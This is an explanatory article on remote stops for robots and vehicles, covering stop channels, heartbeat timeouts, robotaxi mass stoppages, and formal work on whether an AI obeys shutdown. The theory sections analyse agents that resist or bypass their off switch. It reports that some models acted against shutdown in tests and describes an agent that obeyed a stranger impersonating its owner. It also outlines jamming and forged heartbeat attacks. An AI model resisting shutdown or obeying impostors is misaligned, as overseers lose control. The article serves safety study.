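# Remote shutdown of robots as a safety control and a security risk

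## What is a remote stop, and why would a robot need one?

A remote stop is a command, sent from a distance, that halts a machine. Makers and owners of robots, drones and self-driving vehicles use remote stops when a machine is about to hurt someone or starts behaving unexpectedly. A remote stop that leaves the machine off is called a remote shutdown. Both derive from the emergency stop, which a person triggers to prevent harm, usually by pressing a red button on the machine. Allowing the machine to be stopped from a distance creates a security problem, because an unauthorized person may be able to send it commands.

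Even an ordinary escalator stop button can fail in two opposite ways. One is a missed stop, in which somebody should halt the machine and nobody does. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), describes surveillance video that shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. In July, the same escalator trapped a second rider, but the person ahead pressed the button and the rider came away with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). By then the transit authority had run a campaign telling riders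 to use the buttons. One rescue cannot prove that the campaign worked, but the contrast suggests how much a stop depends on people knowing that they may use it.

The opposite failure is a wrongful stop, in which a machine is halted by mistake, by a fault, or by someone with no right to halt it. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once, so a needless press can throw riders off their feet. According to a preliminary assessment reported by ThePrint, passengers fell and were hurt on a crowded escalator at a railway station in Thiruvananthapuram, India, on May 6, 2026, after someone pressed the stop button. The button press may not fully explain the falls. Fletcher (2026) noted in *India’s Southern Railway Orders Probe After Sudden Escalator Reversal* that the press may have been accidental, that the escalator also moved backwards, and that the railway has ordered an inquiry.

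### Why robots run by AI need a stop

An embodied AI system senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as combining classical industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, with software agents built on language models, which can reason and plan but have no bodies. The combined system can hit, cut or run over people, by accident or because someone has tricked the model into it. Perlo and colleagues concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term and that engineers have worked on robot safety for decades.

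The older safety methods relied on robots being predictable, though. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, points out that a factory could map a robot arm's path and put a cage around it. A robot that works out its own plan for cleaning up a spill in an unfamiliar kitchen has no path to map in advance. Barez therefore wants protections that still work when the model is wrong, including a physical emergency brake. This is a good argument for a stop that works independently of the AI, but it doesn't settle who should be able to trigger the stop or from how far away.

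### The path of a stop command

A stop channel is the path a stop command takes to the motors from the person or server that issues it. Robots commonly have one or more of four kinds of channel. The speeds below are typical, but designs vary.

| Channel | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the machine | Anyone within reach | Almost at once | A person close by who sees the button and is willing to press it |
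| Handheld radio | The operator or attendant who carries it | A fraction of a second | Range, charged batteries, a clear radio signal |
| Site controller (a computer that directs the robots in one warehouse or hospital) | Supervisors on the site | Up to a few seconds | The local network and the controller itself |
| Maker's cloud service | The maker's staff, and often the owner through an app | Seconds, or minutes if someone must first log in | Internet access at both ends, the maker's servers, a valid account |

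A stop button usually has a short wired path to the circuit that controls motor power. A stop command sent through the cloud takes a much longer path. It travels from a phone or computer over the internet to the maker's servers, which check the sender's account and forward the command over the internet to the robot's wireless link. An onboard computer must then be working well enough to pass it to the motors. If any of these steps fails, the robot doesn't receive the command or doesn't act on it. Engineers can guard against a lost connection with a heartbeat, a regular "all is well" signal whose absence makes the robot stop by itself. However, the robot then stops whenever the connection is lost, even if it was operating normally.

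In March 2026, three employees at a restaurant in Cupertino, California, struggled to hold a humanoid robot that was dancing too close to a table and knocking things off it. According to TechSpot's description of the video, one of them was also searching her phone, apparently for the controls in the robot's app. Online viewers asked why the robot had no big red button on its back, but The American Bazaar suggested that it could have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use. According to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), the restaurant said that the movements were preprogrammed and the robot was not out of control, and employees said a colleague had started the high-energy routine by accident. The people beside the robot could not stop it quickly, even though it was only following a routine that someone had started.

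### Stopping a machine and correcting it

Machines also differ in what they do once the command arrives. Engineers sort stops into three categories under IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a Danish maker of robot arms, gives short definitions, and the company's arms use all three:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately, and the machine comes to rest without further control. An arm does this when it exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault.
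- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. This is what the arm's emergency stop button does. In the sequence that Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* sets out, all the joints receive a command to stop, and power goes off once they are standing still.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, so that the arm holds its position. Universal Robots uses it for safeguard stops, for example when a person steps into a guarded area.

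The emergency button leaves the power on at first because powered motors can slow an arm under control, and because a sudden loss of power is itself a hazard for some machines. The aim is a safe state, the condition a machine should stop in so that stopping it causes no new harm.

A stop halts a robot but cannot remove the cause of the trouble. The same arms can instead switch to Reduced mode, a second set of safety limits for work close to people, and keep working. An owner can also install new software, and a maker can replace the AI model that plans the robot's actions. Changes like these can remove the cause, but somebody must first work out what went wrong.

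They also require much more control over the machine. Someone who can replace a robot's software can make it do anything its motors allow, while someone who can only halt it can at worst leave it standing where it is, though that is dangerous for a car on a highway. A maker's cloud service may carry both kinds of command, so anyone judging the security of a remote stop has to check what other commands use the same channel.

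### How often nobody stops the machine

Perez tried to count missed stops across AI systems of all kinds, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near-harms. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the database's May 2026 snapshot to develop the coding rules, then gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model read a summary and up to eight reports per incident and, without seeing the other's answers, recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance.

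AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez does not count a later patch, an apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruising, and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez still counts the case as one with no stop. A technical cutoff inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 incidents that did involve a stop. In the rest, a company, a platform, a government agency or a court intervened.

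In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone had a stop available and did not use it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, usually for lack of legal authority (506 cases) and less often for lack of technology (126). In cases of physical harm, however, lack of technology was more common (51 cases) than lack of legal authority (13).

Of those 51 cases, 18 concern chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice, and only 24 concern vehicles or robots. Physical harms from systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision are a closer match for embodied AI. In that set, technology is again the usual gap, by 22 cases to 2.

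In the mall case, and in a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, the missing "technology" was a way to detect the hazard in time. A remote stop would probably have done little in either case, because its operator would have learned of the danger too late. The figures are better evidence that machines lack the means to stop in time than that they lack a remote stop.

The 80% also doesn't measure how often stops fail in general, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that averts harm seldom makes the news. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on feasibility in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, five needed changing. There is no agreement figure for the choice between "legal" and "technical", and Perez's preregistered plan did not include the breakdown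 by type of harm. A gap of 51 to 13 could remain despite a fair amount of misclassification. Still, nine robots are too few for a precise claim about robots, and the coding has no category for wrongful stops, so it cannot be used to compare how common the two failures are.

### Easier to use, easier to abuse

Letting more people reach the stop channel makes missed stops less likely but wrongful stops more likely. Engineers manage this tradeoff with two kinds of control. Authentication proves that a command came from its stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Authorization determines what an authenticated sender may do. For instance, a warehouse might let a shift supervisor halt its robots but let only the maker change their software.

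A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls, whether someone planted it, forgot to remove it or built it in for convenience. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence it. Every radio receiver, site controller and cloud account that can carry a stop command adds to the attack surface.

Perez cites a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when told to by a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent would have passed a test of whether it obeys a command to stop, even though it let a stranger take control of it.

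Escalator stop buttons can work without authentication because a prankster has to stand next to the button, perhaps in view of a camera, and can stop only one machine. Even so, Washington's transit authority feared pranks and did not publicize its escalator stop buttons for years. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled to death when clothing caught in an escalator. An attacker using a remote channel may be in another country, and a site controller or cloud service may accept a fleet command, a single command that acts on many machines at once.

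Yet every check can also block a legitimate stop, such as when the supervisor has forgotten the password or the server that verifies it is down. Doctors face the same conflict with implanted devices. A clinician treating an unconscious patient may need to access the patient's implant without the usual credentials, which is known as emergency access.

Perez would put a clearly marked manual control on the equipment for anyone present to use without credentials, and would generally require authentication for stop commands. That seems right for a robot in a kitchen or restaurant, but a control on the equipment does not help with a drone in the air or a machine too dangerous to approach. Those have to be stopped from a distance, and the person who sees the danger may not have the credentials.

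## What should a machine do when it is told to stop or loses its link?

The simplest way for a machine to respond to a stop command is to cut its power. This is also the right response for most factory equipment. A robot arm bolted to the floor or a wheeled cart comes to rest and then needs neither energy nor a working computer to stay where it is. Safety engineers call such a machine fail-passive, meaning that its safe state is the one without power.

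A walking robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so a humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A car can stand still without power, but if it stops in a live traffic lane another car may hit it, and if it stops across a junction it blocks other traffic, including ambulances. Radio links can also fail, so designers have to decide what the machine should do when no command arrives.

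### Stopping a robot that has to stay on its feet

Engineers at Siemens tried to find out how much of a humanoid's stop function they could certify with existing safety standards. Their paper, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a factory cell, 3 by 1.5 meters, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up a one-inch cube, carries it and puts it down. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guards the open side. If someone breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends the robot a stop command by radio.

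In the required safe state, the robot stands still and balanced with its motors powered. It must stay in that state until an operator has dealt with the cause and acknowledged the stop at a control panel. The manual reset is needed because a person who has walked completely through the light curtain no longer breaks its beams but is inside the cell with the robot.

Stopping a biped too abruptly can topple it, and if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. The light curtain, the controller, the radio and the robot's reception of the message normally add about a tenth of a second before the mechanical stop begins.

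Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds in total. That includes the ordinary radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds (ms), but the radio can be silent for up to 192 ms before the system treats the link as lost, which would bring the total closer to 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 meters per second. At that speed, a person could cover about two meters before the robot stood still, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side, and the robot may also be walking toward them.

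The team tested how the robot responds to a failed link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the network cable behind it and halting the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

Twelve successes are encouraging, but they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. Certification requires much stronger evidence of reliability. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, the last link of the chain is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power, with an estimated 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid, the last link is Unitree's proprietary balancing software, which runs on an ordinary onboard computer, and nobody has established how often it fails. Established methods can therefore cover the light curtain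 and the controller, but not the part of the system that stops the robot. Ding and colleagues claim no certification for the whole system, and they left the rate of false stops, the tolerance for lost messages and the stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

They are also unsure which standard stop category applies. They tentatively compare the maneuver to Category 1, in which power goes off after a controlled stop. A robot that needs power to remain standing looks closer to Category 2, which leaves the power on, at least until someone hangs the robot from a frame or sits it down.

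### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid can stop safely from some positions but not others, so it would help to know at each moment whether a stop would be safe. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?"

Their robot, again a G1, runs two control programs. One does the task, which is to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. The other is a fixed fallback that brings the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. For any state *x* in which the stop might begin, they define

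V(*x*) is the probability that the fallback reaches the upright stance within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or overextended joint on the way.

A state counts as stoppable if V(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with 29 powered joints, and measuring it by letting real robots fall would be slow and expensive. So the team recorded the robot's states during the task, loaded them into a simulator, ran the fallback from each one, and labeled each result safe or unsafe. They then trained a neural network to estimate V from the robot's current state.

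Most moments in an ordinary run are safe and add little to the network's training. The researchers trained a first version on three runs, found the stretches where its errors were largest, sampled those more densely, added three new runs and trained it again. After 17 such rounds in simulation, the monitor correctly identified 87.9% of unsafe states and 94.3% of safe ones, using 7,339 labeled states. Sampling evenly across the same number of runs was slightly more accurate (89.2% and 94.8%) but used 12,564 labeled states.

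On five new runs of the physical robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 30.0% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues consider this caution desirable because a false alarm does less harm than a wrecked robot. But they also propose letting the monitor trigger the fallback by itself, before the robot enters a state from which no stop would work. At this false alarm rate, the monitor would often stop the robot unnecessarily.

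The real-robot figures show only how well the monitor predicts a simulated stop from a real starting position, because the team labeled the recorded states by replaying them in the simulator. Most of the unsafe labels came from picking and placing, where the robot's arms hit something on their way to the set position because the fallback takes no account of the surroundings. A better fallback might remove many of these cases. When the researchers raised the friction of the simulated floor, the sharp stop began to trip the robot, and the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognized fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

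Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold raises this share above 99%, and that this satisfies SIL 2, the second of four levels on an international scale for the reliability of safety functions. Their result does not establish this. They reached 99% only in simulation, with the monitor recognizing just 62% of safe states, and a SIL rating depends on how often the complete function, including its hardware, fails dangerously. Three of the Siemens engineers behind the monitor also worked on the certification study, in which Ding and colleagues more carefully conclude that such a monitor can reduce the risk but, because it learns from data, does not by itself supply the failure rates that a certifier needs.

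### How a heartbeat works

The humanoid in the Siemens cell stood still when its link failed because the system uses a heartbeat. A simpler example is Athena, a 50 kg tracked rescue robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, published the full design, including a handheld remote stop with less than €90 of parts. It works as follows:

1. The handheld unit transmits its current state, either "stop" or "released", 20 times a second over two short-range radio links, Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW. It also transmits about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower radio system built for longer distances.
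2. The receiver on the robot tracks how long ago the last message arrived on any of the three links.
3. As long as the messages are recent and say "released", the receiver holds a signal line at high voltage, and a circuit board lets current through to the motors.
4. If the operator presses the button, the unit sends the new state immediately, without waiting for the next regular message.
5. If 300 ms pass with nothing on any link, the receiver assumes the worst and the board cuts motor power.

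The motors run only while the receiver holds the line high, so a dead receiver should also stop the robot. Cutting the power is usually safe because Athena rests on tracks.

Fabian and colleagues switched the remote a thousand times in each of five settings and measured the delay until the robot's power output changed. The delay averaged 8 ms with a clear view at 12 meters and 33 ms through a stone wall, with a worst case of 128 ms. Over LoRa alone it averaged 249 ms. The 300 ms limit is for messages that never arrive, which these measurements leave out.

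A short limit on how long the robot waits for a message stops it quickly when the link is lost, but also stops it needlessly when a few messages fail to arrive in time. In *Trajectory Guidance*, Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024) set the limit at just 80 ms for a remotely guided car on a German test track, after which the car carried out a preset safety maneuver. But they had a private mobile network, and the car rarely went faster than 5 km/h.

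**A simplified example.** Suppose a robot has one radio link at 20 messages a second and each message has the same chance *p* of getting lost, whatever happened to the one before. A limit of 300 ms then amounts to six lost messages in a row. A false stop begins whenever one message arrives and the next *n* do not, which happens at a rate of

20 × (1 − *p*) × *p*ⁿ per second.

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 6, the rate of false stops is 0.000018 per second, or about one every 15 hours. The table gives the other cases and shows how far a robot moving at Athena's top speed of 1.5 meters per second travels before it starts to react.

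| | Limit of 300 ms (6 messages) | Limit of 600 ms (12 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| False stops, 10% of messages lost | One in about 15 hours | One in about 1,800 years |
| False stops, 20% of messages lost | About 3.7 an hour | One in about 4,200 hours |
| Distance before the robot reacts | 0.45 m | 0.9 m |

Doubling the limit adds half a meter of travel. It would cut false stops from one every quarter of an hour to one every 1,800 years, but only if messages were lost independently of each other. Real losses come in bursts. When a robot drives behind a concrete wall or another transmitter starts up nearby, every message can be lost for a second or more. A link that loses only 1% of its messages, but loses them in one-second outages, fails once every 100 seconds, which causes 36 false stops an hour with either limit.

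So the average loss rate is a poor guide to how a heartbeat will behave, and engineers have to measure how long the gaps last where the robot will work. Athena's three links help somewhat, since an obstacle or interfering signal that blocks one may not block another. The protection is weaker when only LoRa gets through, because its messages come about 110 ms apart and two losses in a row are enough to stop the robot.

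A designer can also split the response into two stages. If the robot in the example dropped to half speed after 300 ms and stopped after 600 ms, it would travel roughly 0.7 meters before it began to stop. At 20% random loss, it would slow down briefly a few times an hour and almost never stop by mistake, but it would still stop in a long outage.

### Cars that brake when the connection drops

Stopping when the link is lost is much harder to justify on a public road. Some companies offer cars that a person drives remotely, using cameras and a mobile network, and a common plan is for the car to brake immediately to a standstill if the connection drops. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines how this would affect the car behind.

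The researchers used drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street and picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another. For each moment, they simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and braking at 3.41 meters per second squared, which is firm but well below the physical limit. The driver behind braked after a set reaction time. They used two models of this driver, one that brakes at a constant 3.41 meters per second squared and one that adjusts speed to the gap ahead and often brakes less hard. They then repeated the simulation with the front vehicle braking half as hard. The table shows the share of starting moments that ended in a collision, with the constant-braking driver first.

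| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes firmly | Front car brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% / 9% | 1% / 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% / 47% | 6% / 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% / 73% | 19% / 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% / 86% | 37% / 83% |

Reaction times of 2 to 2.5 seconds are not extreme, since American road designers assume 2.5 seconds. A driver who sees a red light or a child near the curb is ready to brake, but a lost connection has no visible cause to prepare the driver.

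Brettin and colleagues stress that these are not crash frequencies. Successive frames of a recording show the same two cars, so the 186,000 moments are far from independent, and the simulation leaves out how often connections drop and how often somebody is following closely when they do. The simulated drivers also can't swerve and have no automatic emergency braking. Even when both vehicles braked harder, at 6.5 meters per second squared, about 10% of the moments still ended in a collision with a one-second reaction time. The hazard therefore seems to be real, though its size is unknown.

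Gentler braking reduces the danger to the car behind but increases it for whatever is in front. From 50 km/h, halving the deceleration lengthens the braking distance from about 28 meters to about 57, with nobody driving. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", in which the remote driver's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed, and the driver has to keep that path clear. This protects what is ahead, as long as no pedestrian steps into the corridor after the link fails. If the corridor is short, the car must brake hard, which again endangers the car behind.

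### Robotaxis stranded in traffic

Self-driving taxis depend on remote help, though they don't need a remote driver. In two cities, large numbers of them have stopped at once.

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu, the Chinese internet company, stopped across Wuhan. Police said more than 100 cars were affected and reported no injuries, according to AP. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that some cars stopped on an expressway and that there were minor collisions. The Chinese news site Phoenix, in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributed the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop in place, and described a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. If that is right, the remote-driving problem occurred across a whole city at once. But Baidu had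 not published a cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed.

A better-documented case occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Around 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., almost six hours after the first signals failed.

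In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest by hand. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the unanswered requests. On the other hand, a few badly placed cars did a good deal of harm. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. (Its figure of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis seems to be the number of stops.)

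The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted, but in its filing Waymo blamed the volume of requests, not lost links. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise told Fortune (2025) that he saw no software failure in the cars and that the company lacked the capacity to help so many of them at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there need fewer confirmations.

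Waiting for an answer is a sensible rule for a single car at a dark signal. It failed because one event sent requests from hundreds of cars to the same staff within an hour. The mistake resembles the one in the simplified heartbeat example, where the losses looked harmless as long as each was independent of the last.

### What silence offers an attacker

If a machine halts when it loses its signal, anyone who can block the signal can stop it. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the attacker sends no command to check. Allowing a longer silence before the machine stops also gives little protection. Raising the limit from 300 to 600 ms nearly eliminates false stops from random signal loss, but an attacker only has to jam the radio for another 300 ms. If a whole fleet relies on one cloud service, interrupting that service could strand many cars at once.

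Nobody can remotely stop a machine that keeps running after it loses its link, so an attacker can keep it moving just by blocking the stop command.

The heartbeat also needs authentication, because an attacker who can forge the "all is well" message can keep the robot moving after the real operator has gone silent. Industrial safety protocols do not necessarily prevent this. PROFIsafe, the protocol in the Siemens cell, numbers its messages, times them and adds a checksum to catch accidental errors. But anyone who knows the formula can compute the checksum, so it alone doesn't prove who sent a message.

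For Athena, stopping when the signal is lost is clearly the better choice. A small tracked robot standing still in a laboratory does little damage, and a researcher can walk over and restart it. The choice is harder for the humanoid, because every interruption requires a controlled stop that nobody can yet certify, followed by a manual reset. A few tenths of a second of jamming could leave it idle until somebody comes to reset it. Letting it resume automatically when the signal returns would solve that problem, but it might then start moving beside a person who thought it was stopped.

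Both simple rules are bad for a car in traffic. A better solution is to make the car able to leave the lane and park on its own. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require a self-driving system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with its onboard systems rather than leave the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网科技. A car that can do this will pull over whether the link fails because of a tunnel, an overloaded server or a jammer. But a purely remote-driven car has no such system, and adding one means building much of a self-driving car.

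## Can the AI model itself be relied on to obey a stop command?

A stop command can act on a robot's motors or their power supply, as when Athena's receiver cuts the current, and this halts the robot regardless of what the AI model planning its actions was about to do. Or the command can reach the model as a message, such as "stop now" typed into an app, and then the robot halts only if the model halts it.

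In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model shutdown formally. A person asks the AI to shut down, the AI decides whether to obey, and the system then shuts down or keeps running. They treat obeying and shutting down as separate events because an AI could obey and still leave a helper program running. A stop that acts on the motors bypasses the AI's decision. Much of the theory concerns whether designers could rely on that decision instead.

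### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument that an AI model could be relied on to obey a stop command. It describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

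Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the person knows which it is, the options are worth:

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Defer:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational, well-informed person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, because the person blocks an action only when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm, which gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

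People make mistakes, though. Let *p* be the robot's confidence that the action is good (at least one half) and *e* the chance that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so the robot defers only if *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, meaning that it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

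| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 95% confident expects to do better by bypassing a person who errs 10% of the time. If the robot is certain of its goal, any human error is enough to make it favor bypassing the person. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch.

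But the calculation uses the robot's confidence, which may be misplaced. A robot that is 95% sure the floor is clear because its camera is faulty will also bypass the person who can see a child there. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) therefore warns against building robots on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. But designers can't make a robot doubt everything, because it does less useful work when it has too little confidence in its estimates.

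The main reply is that even a suitably uncertain robot might not defer. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the proof treats deferring as a way to learn, but not every reasonable agent values learning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid asking because the answer could mislead it.

The robot may also mishear. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistook yes for no, or no for yes, slightly more than 1% of the time, asking would lose its advantage. Improving communication can make an AI defer less, as Garber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* when they added a limited channel between the AI and the human.

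### A robot that learns from being stopped

Some robots learn by reinforcement, a form of trial and error in which software earns numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to earn more. Stopping such a robot can teach it behavior its operators don't want. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying boxes matters more. In the same way, a robot could learn to disable its stop button.

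Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption override the robot's choice of action, so that it isn't just another event in the world, like rain. Whether the robot still learns the wrong lesson depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods add the immediate reward *r* to a discounted value for what comes next:

- **Q-learning** uses the best action available in the next situation: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).
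- **Sarsa** uses the action the robot actually takes next: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the current estimate for taking action *a*′ in situation *s*′, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If an operator forces the robot to stand still, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the robot's previous action because standing still has a low value. Q-learning does not use the forced action in that update. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that after many interruptions it still ends up behaving as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa also has this property if its updates use an action it would have chosen itself.

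The proof requires the learner to keep exploring, so a press of the button must sometimes have no effect early in training. The chance of this falls toward zero as training continues. An ignored press is harmless in a simulation but unacceptable for the emergency stop of a real robot. Orseau and Armstrong also doubt that every learning method can easily be made safe in this way, and they single out policy search, a family of methods that developers now commonly use to train language models.

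The result is also narrow. It shows that interruptions need not spoil learning, but not that a robot's best plan will let people stop it, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it complementary to their own result. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for a scheduled stop, for example by putting down what it is carrying.

### Why a useful agent might interfere with its button

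In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an AI agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley proves three theorems, in which "prefers" means only that the agent acts as if it ranked the outcomes.

1. An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
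2. An agent that discriminates well between outcomes will usually have such a preference. Imagine an agent that looks for facts, with a short or a long run in which to find between 0 and 5 of them. If it always prefers more facts in runs of equal length, it can be neutral between a short and a long run in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs. For instance, if it is neutral between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one.
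3. A patient agent will pay to influence the button. If it would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 now, it will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown before the next step.

The theorems hold only for agents that meet certain conditions. Most of these conditions require basic consistency, such as preferring A to C if the agent prefers A to B and B to C. But the first theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Designers could try to train the agent to be averse to tampering. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance, because nobody could tell whether the agent had learned to avoid tampering in general or only the kinds it met in training. A large enough reward might also outweigh the aversion.

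In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is also evidence that something is wrong, which should lower the agent's estimate of what it would achieve by continuing.

Thorstad also objects that a remedy developed by Thornley and others makes agents perform worse. The remedy trains agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In a simple game where an agent can prolong its run to collect more coins, a fully neutral agent does so only half the time, no matter how many coins are available.

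Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that an agent will defy a direct request. But he is arguing against the claim that AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A robot has to meet a much stricter standard. A factory could not accept an arm that ignored one stop command in a thousand, even if the worst result was a broken wrist. Perez says some models have acted against shutdown in tests, but that the scenarios were stylized and don't show how common such behavior is.

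### Whose stop command should a model obey?

Thorstad's reply also raises a security problem. If a stop request works by changing the model's beliefs, it works for anyone whose messages the model accepts as true. The software agent that shut itself down for a stranger had identified its owner mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation. If a model obeys every stop message, any impostor who can reach it can stop it.

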